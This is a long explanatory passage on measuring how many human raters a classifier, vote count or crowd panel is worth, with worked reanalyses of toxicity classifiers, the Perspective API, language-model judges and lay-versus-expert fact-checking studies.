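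Neither sample resembled ordinary Wikipedia traffic. Wulczyn and colleagues also tested the classifier on random comments, with its threshold set so that it flagged as many comments as the workers had judged to be attacks. It flagged 0.34% of the acceptable comments, but 37% of its flags were wrong because acceptable comments were much more common than attacks. With the same error rates on the blocked users' comments, about 3% of its flags would have been wrong. Human panels also get a larger share of their flags wrong when attacks are rare, so the classifier's rater equivalence might not fall on live traffic. But matching several people would not make the classifier safe to use for deleting comments.

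Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that their 4,053 crowd workers may have judged attacks differently from the Wikipedia community, so the results don't show how many Wikipedia administrators it would take to match the classifier. They also estimated that only 18% of attacks in 2015 led to a warning or a block within a week, so the realistic alternative to the classifier was usually no action, not a panel.

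### The credibility of news on Twitter

*CREDBANK* (Mitra and Gilbert, 2015) is a dataset of events discussed on Twitter. Software grouped tweets into topics, and crowd workers picked out the topics that were real events. Thirty workers then read tweets about each event, within hours of its appearance there, and rated it on a five-point scale from "certainly inaccurate" to "certainly accurate". These ratings measure how credible an event seemed at the time, which may differ from whether it was true. The original dataset had 1,049 events, and the version in the reanalysis had 1,377.

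In 2017, Mitra, Gilbert and a colleague published a classifier that used the language of tweets about an event to predict what share of workers would choose "certainly accurate". It sorted events into four groups: more than 90% of workers, 80–90%, 60–80%, and less than 60%. Its precision and its recall, the share of a group's events that it correctly found, were between 50% and 75%. In a 2017 Georgia Tech press release, Gilbert suggested that the result, combined with other signals, "could be an important building block of an automated system".

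Resnick and colleagues found that this classifier was equivalent to 0.48 human raters. Across all events, 79.7% of the ratings were "certainly accurate". In the classifier's four groups, from highest to lowest, the figures were 83.1%, 80.0%, 77.6% and 77.7%. The events in the lowest group, which should have had less than 60%, therefore received almost the same ratings as the average event.

Precision and recall did not reveal this weakness because they only count how often an event lands in the right group, not how much the groups' actual ratings differ or how well the base rate alone would have predicted those ratings. The actual ratings also limit how precise the classifier could have been. The events it placed in the lowest group had an average rating of 77.7%, which would be impossible if more than 56% of them belonged there, even if every worker had called the rest "certainly accurate".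 Precision was therefore at most 56% for the events that would matter most to a platform looking for rumours.

The equivalent human process would get one worker's rating per event for 48% of the events. For these, it would predict an 81.4% chance that another worker would choose "certainly accurate" if the first had, and a 73.1% chance if the first had not. For the rest, it would use the base rate of 79.7%.

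Even one worker's rating of an event barely helps predict another's. Before anyone rates an event, the uncertainty about a worker's rating is about 0.73 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Knowing one other worker's rating reduces it by only about 0.005 bits, and knowing the classifier's output reduces it by 0.0023. In both cases the best guess about the next rating is always "certainly accurate", so neither would ever change a yes-or-no prediction. Rater equivalence only compares a classifier with people, so it has to be accompanied by an absolute score to show when the people are themselves poor predictors.

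### Votes on Reddit

Reddit uses net votes, meaning upvotes minus downvotes, to rank posts. In a 2018 study by Glenski, Resnick and colleagues, people saw pairs of images from Reddit and chose the one they preferred. Net votes predicted these choices reliably only when the two images had very different totals.

For the reanalysis, Resnick and colleagues treated the votes as a classifier that always picks the image with more net votes. People preferred the left image 57.8% of the time when it had more net votes, and 42.8% of the time when the right image did. The vote totals predicted another person's choice as well as a panel of 2.39 people would, so asking three people would predict it better, even though most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes. This may be because voters did not compare the two images directly, and a post's total also depends on how many people happened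 to see it.

The agreement rate of about 57% on image pairs cannot be compared directly with the 80% that anyone could reach on the Twitter events by always answering "certainly accurate". That constant answer is worth zero people because it requires no ratings of the event in question. In the image pairs, the two sides were about equally likely to win, and people's tastes differed so much that even two or three opinions gave only a small advantage over guessing.

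The choice of combiner mattered most in this case. With the frequency combiner, the votes appeared to be worth 11.41 people instead of 2.39. That combiner is so overconfident after a few votes that small panels scored worse than answering 50% for every pair would. The comparison was also uneven, because the researchers had calibrated the votes but the frequency combiner did not calibrate the panels. The Wikipedia comparison was uneven in the other direction, because the classifier was uncalibrated. Calibrating only one side can change the result by several people.

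### What became of the Perspective API

The Wikipedia project led to the Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. A website could send it a comment and receive a score from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make people leave a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service covered 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers such as the New York Times used it for their comment sections, and AI developers used it to filter training data and test their models.

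Jigsaw is now closing Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and says that the company won't provide direct help with migration. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. On the support forum of Discourse, a maker of discussion software, replies to users of its Perspective plugin recommend general language models instead.

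The reanalysis of the 2016 classifier does not apply to Perspective's later versions. Jigsaw retrained the model several times without giving users a way to choose or identify a version. Hartmann and colleagues report that other researchers rescored a large set of prompts with a newer version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. A rater equivalence measured before such an update could be badly wrong afterwards.

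The meaning of the score changed too. The original classifier predicted the share of workers who would see an attack, so 0.7 meant seven out of ten workers. Some researchers still read Perspective's scores this way. For example, *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025) takes 0.7 to mean that seven out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. But Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that the scores match neither the level of agreement among raters nor how often comments are toxic on a real site. If the artificial balance were the only problem, a score of 0.7 would mean a 21% chance of toxicity on a site where 10% of comments are toxic, and about 2% on a site where 1% are.

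Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. Where a dataset includes several people's labels for each text, researchers will still be able to calculate how many raters it would take to match the archived version of Perspective.

### Language models and Perspective on toxicity

Recent tests mostly favour language models over Perspective. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) compared Perspective with two OpenAI products, GPT-4o and the Moderation API, a separate service for detecting harmful content, on 1,592 reader comments from German newspapers. Labellers, some of them professional moderators, had classified 329 of the comments as hate speech.

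| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without examples | 80.5% | 52.1% | 68.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 69.8% | 37.7% | 70.3% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.38 | 77.3% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 81.0% | 58.8% | 27.7% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 79.7% | 85.7% | 1.8% |
| Flagging nothing | 79.3% | none | 0% |

Accuracy is misleading here because most of the comments were acceptable. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective had the highest accuracy in the test but missed almost three-quarters of the hate speech. At 0.8, which is within the range Jigsaw recommended for research, it found only 6 of the 329 hateful comments and was barely more accurate than a system that flagged nothing. GPT-4o found more than two-thirds of the hate speech, but nearly half of its flags were wrong.

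The test gave GPT-4o some advantages. Its prompt contained the definition of hate speech that the labellers had used, whereas Perspective applied its own definition of toxicity. The researchers then had three people recheck 313 labels that differed from GPT-4o's, and changed 201 of them, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy without examples in the prompt from 80.5% to 87.7%. The recheck could only raise GPT-4o's score, because it left out the labels that GPT-4o had matched, where both the model and the original labellers might have been wrong. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured the model.

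Other studies also found Perspective weaker than language models, but they disagree about which kind of model should replace it. *Optimus* (2025) reports average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 90.3% for classifiers built on Meta's Llama 2 and 70% for Perspective. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), Perspective's accuracy was no better than chance, and smaller language models trained specifically for the task did slightly better than large general-purpose ones. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025) used language models because Perspective estimates how likely a post is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. The models' severity ratings correlated reasonably strongly with human ratings. Llama 2 and GPT-4o date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may outperform Perspective by more.

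None of these comparisons shows how many human raters a language model can match, but *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. For each of 120 online comments, at least 50 US crowd workers from a particular group, such as women, had said whether they found it toxic. Language models then estimated what percentage of the group would find it toxic. For women, a single model estimate was about as close to the actual percentage as the average of three to five women's own answers.

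That range probably overstates the model's value, for the same reason that the frequency combiner overstated the value of Reddit votes. One woman's yes or no, used directly as an estimate, implies that either 100% or 0% of women find the comment toxic. A better combiner would move that estimate towards the percentages typical of other comments, so it would take fewer women to match the model.

The models also did worse when Amin and colleagues asked about narrower or less common groups. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes increased its error. The reasoning traces suggest that the models had started judging comments against a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how people would react.

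## Lay raters judging headlines, compared with fact-checkers

The crowd workers who labelled Wikipedia comments were lay raters, so a classifier that matches several of them may still fall short of a professional. The gap depends on how many lay raters it takes to match one expert. Fact-checking is a useful test because platforms have begun to rely on ordinary users for work they used to give to professionals. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) discusses this change at X and Meta. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) describe how platforms are also adding AI to "community notes", in which users check one another's posts.

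Two experiments published in 2021 compared panels of lay raters with fact-checkers and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Both tested the lay panel's combined rating in place of the usual classifier output, and the fact-checkers supplied both the benchmark and the reference labels.

### A crowd that read only headlines

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, started with 796 articles from Facebook. Facebook had selected them using software that favoured articles about civic or health topics, articles its models predicted to be misleading, and articles that were spreading widely. The team removed dead links and articles with no factual claim in the headline or opening sentence, then drew 207 at random from the rest.

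Three freelance fact-checkers read every article in full and spent up to 30 minutes researching its central claim. The lay raters were 1,128 Americans from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each saw only the headline and lede of 20 articles, and half also saw the publisher's web domain. They spent 36 seconds per article on average, so few can have looked anything up. Both groups rated the articles on seven scales, including accuracy, reliability and lack of bias, and the researchers averaged the seven answers into one score.

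The three fact-checkers often disagreed. The correlation between their scores averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.53 to 0.81 across the three pairs. The average was 0.56 on the 109 political articles and 0.69 on the others. When the fact-checkers sorted the articles into categories such as "true", "misleading" and "false", all three chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three chose different ones for the remaining 8.7%.

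Poor recruitment probably doesn't explain this. The ratings of four journalists who checked the same articles had an average correlation of 0.67, and an earlier study found a correlation of 0.66 between FactCheck.org and PolitiFact. Published verdicts can look more consistent. beSpacific's *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* quotes a 2023 study of 22,349 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact, which found that the two generally agreed. But those organisations choose which claims to check, and they may avoid the less clear-cut ones.

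Allen and colleagues then simulated lay panels of 2 to 26 people, each with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. They averaged each panel's scores and correlated the result with the three fact-checkers' average score.

| Lay panel | Correlation with the fact-checkers' average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 people, publisher shown | 0.58 | 0.51–0.65 |
| 12 people, publisher hidden | 0.57 | 0.50–0.63 |
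| 22 people, publisher shown | 0.66 | 0.61–0.71 |

The panels of 8 and 12 people were the smallest whose correlation did not differ significantly from the correlation of 0.62 between fact-checkers. Panels of 22 or more people who saw the publisher had correlations significantly above 0.62. MIT News' *Study* reported that crowds could be "virtually as effective" as professionals, at about $0.90 per story.

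The researchers also tested whether the panel's average could distinguish articles that most of the fact-checkers had called true from the rest. AUC levelled off at about 26 people, at 0.86 with the publisher shown and 0.83 without. AUC was between 0.90 and 0.92 on the 102 articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous, and between 0.74 and 0.78 on the other 105. The main analysis gives no AUC for a single fact-checker, so these figures can't show whether the panel was as good as one.

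The team turned the average into a decision by choosing a cutoff on part of the data and applying it to the rest. A panel of 26 was then right on about 83% of the articles on which the three professionals agreed and 74% of the others. Even the lower error rate, about one article in six, would be high for removing articles or attaching warning labels. Allen and colleagues instead recommend using the average to lower an article's position in the news feed gradually, so that any single mistake does less harm.

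Lay raters agreed more with the fact-checkers if they were Democrats rather than Republicans, knew more about politics, or scored higher on a test of analytical thinking. A panel of 26 people from just one of these groups was not significantly better than a mixed panel of the same size. But such panels needed only about half as many people as mixed ones to correlate with the fact-checkers as strongly as the fact-checkers correlated with each other.

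### Not significantly different is not equal

A non-significant result means only that the data could not rule out a difference of zero. The panel of eight lay raters scored 0.58 against a benchmark of 0.62, and its confidence interval reached down to 0.51. The data are therefore compatible with eight lay raters meeting the benchmark or falling clearly below it.

The panel size at which the gap stops being significant also depends on how many articles the researchers used. With about 50 articles instead of 207, the confidence intervals would have been about twice as wide, and an even smaller panel would have counted as indistinguishable from the fact-checkers simply because there was less evidence. To support a claim that the crowd equals the fact-checkers, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a gap matters, say 0.05, and then show that the data rule out a larger one.

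Rater equivalence doesn't have this problem, because it depends on where the power curve reaches the benchmark. In the published figures, panels that saw the publisher reached 0.62 with somewhere between 8 and 22 people. Allen gave MIT News a range of 10 to 15, which falls within that span.

### An easier target for the crowd

A more serious flaw in the comparison is that the crowd had an easier target than the fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues scored each lay panel against the average of three fact-checkers, but their benchmark of 0.62 is the correlation between one fact-checker and another, and an average is easier to predict than one person's score. Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) raised this objection in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, a later study that used articles from both experiments. *Survey Equivalence*, which Allen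 and colleagues cite for their benchmark, avoids the mismatch.

The size of the advantage can be estimated. If the three fact-checkers' scores are equally spread out and have an average correlation of r with one another, then for any other set of ratings:

correlation with the average of three = average correlation with one × √(3 / (1 + 2r))

With r = 0.62, the multiplier is about 1.16. The table uses it to fill in the scores that the main comparison left out.

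| Source of the ratings | Against the average of three fact-checkers | Against one fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| 8 lay raters, publisher shown | 0.58 | 0.50 (estimated) |
| 22 lay raters, publisher shown | 0.66 | 0.57 (estimated) |
| One fact-checker | 0.72 (estimated) | 0.62 |

The estimate of 0.72 is for a fourth fact-checker who agrees with the other three as well as they agree among themselves. The four journalists' ratings give a similar figure, since their average had a correlation of 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average, which implies about 0.70 for a typical single journalist. The panel of 22 therefore probably agreed with the fact-checkers less than a single professional would, although its confidence interval extends to 0.71, so the two could be equal.

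Allen and colleagues also ran the fairer comparison, scoring the lay panels against one fact-checker at a time in a supplementary figure. Resnick and colleagues report that the average of fifty lay raters was slightly worse than a single fact-checker on this measure, which is a very different result from a panel of 8 or 12 matching one.

The lay raters came impressively close to the fact-checkers, given that they saw only a headline and a lede. But fifty people at 36 seconds each spend about 30 minutes on an article, the most time a fact-checker was allowed. A panel of that size would save money only because lay raters are paid less, and its main attraction for a platform is that lay raters are easier to find.

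The finding about political news holds up better. Lay panels agreed with the fact-checkers' average about equally well on political and nonpolitical articles, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another less on political ones. With the same correction, the fair benchmark is about 0.67 for political articles and 0.77 for the others. A panel that scored 0.66 on both would be well behind one fact-checker on nonpolitical articles but about level on political ones, because the fact-checkers' disagreement lowers the benchmark there.

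beSpacific also reproduces the abstract of a later review, which found strong correlations between crowds and fact-checkers across many designs and groups of participants. That supports using lay ratings as a source of information. It doesn't establish that they equal a professional's, because a strong correlation can still be lower than the one a professional would achieve.

### Fresh stories from low-quality sites

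Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, asked whether a crowd could identify false news soon after publication, when platforms would most need that information. They collected 12,883 evaluations of 135 popular articles, all made within 72 hours of publication. The articles came from three groups of low-quality news sites: left-leaning, right-leaning and those without a clear political slant. The researchers used a fixed rule to select the most popular recent article from each group, which left them little room to choose easy or hard examples.

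*Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, by New York University's CSMaP, describes the centre's study, in which about 90 American adults and six professional fact-checkers evaluated each article. The lay raters received the full article. The researchers drew simulated panels of 1 to 25 people and treated the fact-checkers' most common answer as correct. The benchmark was how often one fact-checker agreed with most of the others.

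Sanderson and Tucker (2021), in *A Modest Ox*, report the main results:

| Method | Accuracy | One fact-checker |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules, such as the most common answer in the panel | Below 63% | 72.8% |
| Simple rules, only people with high political knowledge | 64% | 72.8% |
| Best machine-learning models | 68% | 69.4% |

The machine-learning models learned how to combine the panel's answers. Most did no better than the simple rules, but two reached 68%, one using a panel of 25 ordinary people and the other a panel of 10 with high political knowledge. The benchmark in the last row is lower because it covers a different set of articles. The remaining gap of 1.4 percentage points would amount to about two of 135 articles, far too few to show that fact-checkers were better than the best models.

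The improvement suggests that the simple rules failed to use some of the information in the lay ratings, much as a poor method of combining ratings lowers a power curve. However, a model that learns to predict fact-checkers' judgements needs articles that fact-checkers have already judged. Such a model is a classifier that uses lay ratings as an input, and its accuracy could fall when the news changes. The two models singled out as the best of several may also have done well by chance, because they were compared on so few articles.

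Sampling error affects the simpler comparison too. Resnick and colleagues calculate that a method with a true accuracy of 65% could score about 8 points higher or lower on 135 articles by chance, so they think the crowd of 25, at 62%, and the single fact-checker, which they put at 69%, may have been equally good. That margin applies to each score separately. The uncertainty about the gap depends on how often the crowd and the fact-checker made the same mistakes, because they judged the same articles. The evidence still favours the fact-checker, but not decisively.

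Godel and colleagues also scored the crowd and the fact-checkers against slightly different targets. They scored the crowd against all the fact-checkers, but had to score each fact-checker against only the others. A smaller group's most common answer is less stable, which probably lowered the benchmark and helped the crowd. But they counted ties as "not misinformation", and Resnick and colleagues note that this could have raised the benchmark instead. Either way, leaving one person out of a group of six changes the target much less than replacing an average of three people with one.

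### Why one crowd did better than the other

When both experiments are scored fairly, their results differ less than they first appeared to. Allen and colleagues' lay panels were slightly worse than one fact-checker, and Godel and colleagues' panels were probably worse by a wider margin. Sanderson and Tucker identify three differences that could explain the remaining gap between the results.

The first is the choice of articles. Allen and colleagues' set included mainstream publishers, and a publisher's reputation is a much more useful clue when good and bad outlets are mixed together than when every article comes from a low-quality site. Sanderson and Tucker say that in their unpublished research, ordinary people were significantly better at judging news from mainstream sources. When Allen and colleagues repeated their analysis on headlines that researchers had chosen for an earlier study,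 the crowd did substantially better than it had on Facebook's articles.

Facebook's selection of the articles is a weakness because Allen and colleagues could not audit it. They acknowledge that the company might have supplied articles unusually easy to classify. MIT News also discloses that Allen had worked at Facebook and still had a financial interest in the company. The better results on the other headlines make it less likely that Facebook deliberately chose easy articles, but they don't show that the articles were typical of what fact-checkers receive.

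Timing may also matter. Many of Allen and colleagues' articles were months or years old when people rated them, so some lay raters may have remembered how a story turned out. Godel and colleagues' raters judged articles within three days of publication, often before any fact-checking organisation had published a verdict. Their result is therefore more relevant to a platform that has to act while a story is spreading, while Allen and colleagues' conditions are closer to those of an appeal or audit weeks later.

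The third difference is whether people saw the whole article, and its effect is harder to predict. A full article offers more evidence, but a well-written false story can also be more persuasive in full. In Allen and colleagues' experiment, the fact-checkers read the article and the crowd did not. If an accurate article had a misleading headline, the two groups could disagree without either being mistaken, and the disagreement would have counted against the crowd.

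Both experiments also used a modest professional benchmark. Godel and colleagues' fact-checkers relied on internet research and did not call original sources, which professional fact-checkers often do. Sanderson and Tucker expect that a fuller process would have raised the fact-checkers' accuracy. If so, both experiments understate the gap between a lay panel and the most thorough professional fact-checking, which a platform would rarely have the time or money to do.

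In both experiments, the researchers recruited the raters and assigned the articles, which makes it hard for a coordinated group to take over a panel. Allen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to Twitter's Birdwatch, the forerunner of X's community notes, because users there could choose what to rate.

### When scientists set the standard

A smaller experiment shows how much the result depends on which experts provide the reference labels. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (Bhuiyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used 50 popular articles about climate and the environment, a subject on which scientists largely agree. The lay raters were 26 freelancers from Upwork and 49 students, mostly from journalism and media schools. The experts were three climate scientists and three journalists. Everyone read all 50 articles and rated their credibility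 from 1 to 5.

The researchers averaged the ratings in each group and compared the groups by Spearman correlation.

| Source of the ratings | Against three scientists | Against three journalists |
|---|---|---|
| 15 students | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 15 Upwork workers | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 3 journalists | 0.77 | – |
| 3 scientists | – | 0.77 |

Both lay panels agreed less with the scientists than the three journalists did, and enlarging the panels to 25 people did not help. The comparison is fair here because the lay panels and the journalists had the same target. But the gap is only 0.04 to 0.06, and with 50 articles and three journalists it could easily be due to chance.

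The flat curve is more informative than the gap. With 15 people each, the student and Upwork panels had a correlation of about 0.9 with each other, so most of the individual noise had already cancelled out. They fell short of matching the scientists mainly because of shared error, the mistakes that a group's members have in common and that adding members does not remove. Hiring hundreds more people from the same pools would probably have made little difference.

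The lay panels matched the scientists' ratings less closely than the journalists did, but that counts as error only if the scientists were right. When the journalists' ratings are the standard, the same lay ratings do better than the scientists', with 0.85 or 0.89 for fifteen lay raters compared with 0.77 for three climate scientists.

Bhuiyan and colleagues also compared the crowds with individual experts. Each scientist's correlation with the other two was between 0.62 and 0.72, so 15 lay raters did about as well as one scientist. As in Allen and colleagues' experiment, this comparison slightly favours the crowd, because it measures the lay panels against all three scientists but each scientist against only the other two.

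The experts' written explanations suggest why the two professions differed. The scientists concentrated on whether an article's claims were accurate and well supported, while the journalists gave more weight to the publication's reputation and to professional standards. Lay raters may have agreed more with the journalists because they can judge a publisher's reputation more easily than climate evidence. Bhuiyan and colleagues suggest matching the criteria to the article, using journalists' criteria for a report on a conference and scientists' criteria for a report on a new finding.

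## Lay raters who search for evidence, compared with journalists

Probably few of Allen and colleagues' lay raters checked an article's claims. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence*, Resnick and colleagues tested whether lay raters' judgements come closer to those of professionals when they do some research first. The team reused articles from both earlier experiments and scored lay raters and journalists against the same target.

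### Three ways to judge an article

The team combined the 207 articles that Allen and colleagues had drawn from Facebook's selection with 165 that Godel and colleagues had collected between November 2019 and February 2020 (Atreja, Hemphill and Resnick, 2023, *Remove, Reduce, Inform*). Four links stopped working during the study, which left 368 articles.

Four journalists independently rated how misleading each article was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Their average rating was below 3 for 181 articles and above 5 for 92, so as a group they found about three-quarters of the articles fairly clear cases.

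The lay raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and worked under one of three conditions. In the no-research condition, they viewed the article and gave a judgement. In the own-search condition, they also had to search for corroborating evidence and submit a link to the best they found. In the link-review condition, they looked at links that own-search raters had submitted, and did no searching themselves. Every article received 54 lay ratings in each condition.

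The researchers scored each lay panel by averaging its ratings of each article and correlating the averages with the ratings of one held-out journalist. They scored the other journalists against that same journalist, both individually and as a panel of three. This removed the flaw in Allen and colleagues' main comparison, which gave the crowd an easier target than the journalists had.

| Condition | Lay raters equal to one journalist | Lay raters equal to three journalists |
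|---|---|---|
| No research | 7.69 | More than 54 |
| Own search | 3.40 | 15.22 |
| Link review | 3.80 | More than 54 |

Either kind of research halved the number of lay raters needed to match one journalist. Only panels whose members searched for evidence themselves also matched three journalists, and those with sixteen or more people did better than the three journalists. In the other two conditions, even a panel of all 54 raters did worse than three journalists.

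The number of lay raters needed to match three journalists depends on whether the lay raters do research, and is about 10 when they search for evidence themselves and about 23 when they do no research.

### Why the earlier experiments seemed to disagree

Allen and colleagues concluded that a small crowd could match a fact-checker, while Godel and colleagues concluded that a crowd of 25 could not. Both can be right, because the result depends on what the lay raters do, which articles they judge and how many professionals they have to match.

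The no-research result of 7.69 is close to the panel of eight in Allen and colleagues' main finding, but partly by coincidence. In the fairer comparison, even fifty of their raters did slightly worse than one fact-checker. The later study's raters could read the full articles, which Allen and colleagues' raters had not seen. But the later study also added articles from other sources and used different professionals, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from reading more.

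The choice of articles probably explains much of the difference from Godel and colleagues' result. They had collected articles from both mainstream and low-quality sites, but left the mainstream ones out of their analysis because fact-checkers had called nearly all of them true. The later study kept these 66 articles, so a publisher's reputation was a more useful clue. Godel and colleagues also reduced each panel's judgements to its most common answer, whereas an average on a seven-point scale preserves differences in degree.

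Godel and colleagues' pessimism still holds if a platform wants people who do no research to be more accurate than one journalist. On these articles, no panel of up to 54 such people could match three journalists.

### Truth, group offset and noise

Resnick and colleagues explain their results by splitting each judgement into the truth about the article, an offset that the rater's group shares, and noise specific to that rater.

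Suppose an article deserves a 6 for misleadingness, but its professional-looking website leads lay raters to give it a 4 on average. The lay group's offset is then −2. A rater who gives it a 3 has added −1 of individual noise. Averaging many lay ratings would remove the noise but not the offset, so the result would be very close to 4 instead of 6.

An offset that is the same for every article does not affect a correlation. If lay raters scored everything two points too low, they would still put the articles in the right order. The offset becomes a problem when it varies between articles, and this variation is shared error. For example, a smart website design might lower the ratings of some misleading articles but not others.

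Journalists can also have a shared offset, since they may trust the same publications or apply the same professional norms. The target in this study was always another journalist, so any such offset gave the journalists an advantage over the lay raters. A panel of sixteen lay raters who searched still did better than three journalists. However, the lay raters' searches may have led them to articles by journalists, which would have given them some of the same offset.

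In the University of Michigan's *Reviewing evidence improves crowdworkers’ misinformation judgments, reduces partisan bias* (2023), Resnick suggests that crowd workers' judgements could be used as ground truth where journalists are too expensive or unavailable, but only if the workers search for evidence first. The experiment supports the slightly narrower claim that these judgements could replace those of journalists, because nobody knows how often the four journalists were wrong.

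### The ceiling on a panel's score

Two numbers are enough to calculate how quickly extra lay raters stop helping. The first, r₁, is the average correlation between one lay rater and a journalist, and the second, p, is the average correlation between two lay raters.

Put everyone's ratings on a scale on which they have a variance of 1. The covariance between one lay rater and the journalist is then r₁, so the covariance between the sum of k lay ratings and the journalist is k × r₁. The variance of that sum is k, from the individual raters, plus k(k − 1)p, from the correlations between them. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, and the journalist's is 1, so:

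panel's correlation = k × r₁ / √(k + k(k − 1)p) = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)p))

Dividing the sum by k to get an average leaves the correlation unchanged. As k grows, the correlation approaches a ceiling of r₁/√p. The ceiling exists because two raters who both follow the truth, even imperfectly, will have correlated ratings. If lay raters' ratings were uncorrelated, p would be zero and there would be no ceiling.

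In the own-search condition, r₁ was 0.521 and p was 0.47. In the no-research condition, they were 0.463 and 0.42. The formula then gives these correlations with a held-out journalist:

| Lay raters | No research | Own search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 18 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 54 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| No limit | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The researchers observed the same 0.74 for 18 people who searched for evidence. One journalist's correlation with another was about 0.65, and the average of three journalists reached 0.73. The ceiling for lay raters who did no research was 0.71, so even thousands of them could match one journalist but not three.

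Searching made lay raters agree more with one another. If p had risen to 0.47 while r₁ stayed at 0.463, the ceiling would have fallen to 0.68. Instead it rose to 0.76, because agreement with the journalists (r₁) increased by proportionally more than the square root of p. A platform trying to improve its raters should therefore check that they agree more with experts, not just with each other.

Even a very large panel of journalists could not perfectly predict a held-out journalist's ratings, because those ratings contain noise too. With a correlation of 0.65 between journalists, the same formula gives a ceiling of √0.65, or about 0.81. Lay raters who searched came within 0.05 of this ceiling, and those who did no research came within 0.10. These gaps measure how far each lay group's shared judgement differs from the journalists'.

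The formula is an approximation, since it replaces the correlations between particular people with two averages. Compared with the measured equivalents, it gives slightly too few lay raters per journalist:

| Condition | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| No research | 6.6 | 7.69 |
| Own search | 3.1 | 3.40 |
| Link review | 3.5 | 3.80 |

The formula is less precise near the ceiling, where the power curve is nearly flat. For three journalists, it gives about 13 lay raters who search, compared with 15.22 measured. But the score of 0.73 is rounded, and a true score of 0.725 would imply 11 lay raters, while 0.735 would imply 16. So the finding that three journalists are equivalent to "about fifteen" searchers is much less secure than the finding that one is equivalent to three or four.

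The formula is much older than crowd work. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) reports that Hogarth used it in 1978 to study how many experts a decision maker should consult, and that later tests confirmed its main predictions even where some of its assumptions did not hold. *Averaging Multiple Judges to Improve Validity* (Tsujimoto, Hamilton and Berger, 1990) found that a simple equation very accurately predicted the validity of averaged judgements for panels of different sizes.

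Broomell and Budescu also give a formula for how many independent experts would be as useful as J experts whose average correlation is p. The number is J / (1 + (J − 1)p). They describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine whose forecasts of its annual advertising pages had an average correlation of 0.60. By this formula, the thirteen were as useful as about 1.6 independent forecasters. The 54 lay raters who searched were as useful as about 2.1 independent raters of the same quality.

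The same limit applies to panels of classifiers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

### When no number of lay raters is enough

Lay raters' agreement with experts can be so limited that no number of lay raters matches one expert. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reanalysed 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowd workers had each rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

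The crowd workers agreed with one another reasonably well. The correlation between one worker's ratings and the average of the other four was between 0.61 and 0.63 on each of the four qualities. But the correlation between the crowd's average and the experts' average was between 0.01 and 0.07. Applying the ceiling formula to these figures suggests that the average of an unlimited number of crowd workers would still correlate below 0.1 with the experts.

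The crowd workers' ratings varied with the news article being summarised, so the workers were not just clicking at random. But their ratings did not vary with the system that had written the summary, as the experts' ratings did. Narayanan could not identify the cause. Both groups had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, which would have increased their agreement. The results don't prove that the experts were right.

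A platform could easily miss this problem if it checked only whether its lay raters agreed with each other. High agreement shows that averaging their ratings will produce a stable answer, but the platform needs some expert labels for the same items to test whether that answer resembles an expert's.

### Did searching help, or did it drive away careless raters?

The own-search condition demanded more work, and 28% of people passed recruitment, compared with 41% in the no-research condition and 39% in the link-review condition. If the people who gave up were the least careful, the remaining raters would have looked better even if searching had not improved their judgements.

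If both conditions attracted similar people, the search requirement eliminated about a third of those who would otherwise have qualified. A much smaller loss could produce the improvement in a single rater's score. If one in nine no-research raters had answered at random, removing them would have raised the average correlation with a journalist from 0.463 to 0.521.

The link-review condition is the best evidence against this explanation. It lost only about 5% more people than the no-research condition, yet the number of lay raters needed to match one journalist fell from 7.69 to 3.80. Losing so few extra people is unlikely to have had such a large effect, so seeing evidence probably improved the judgements.

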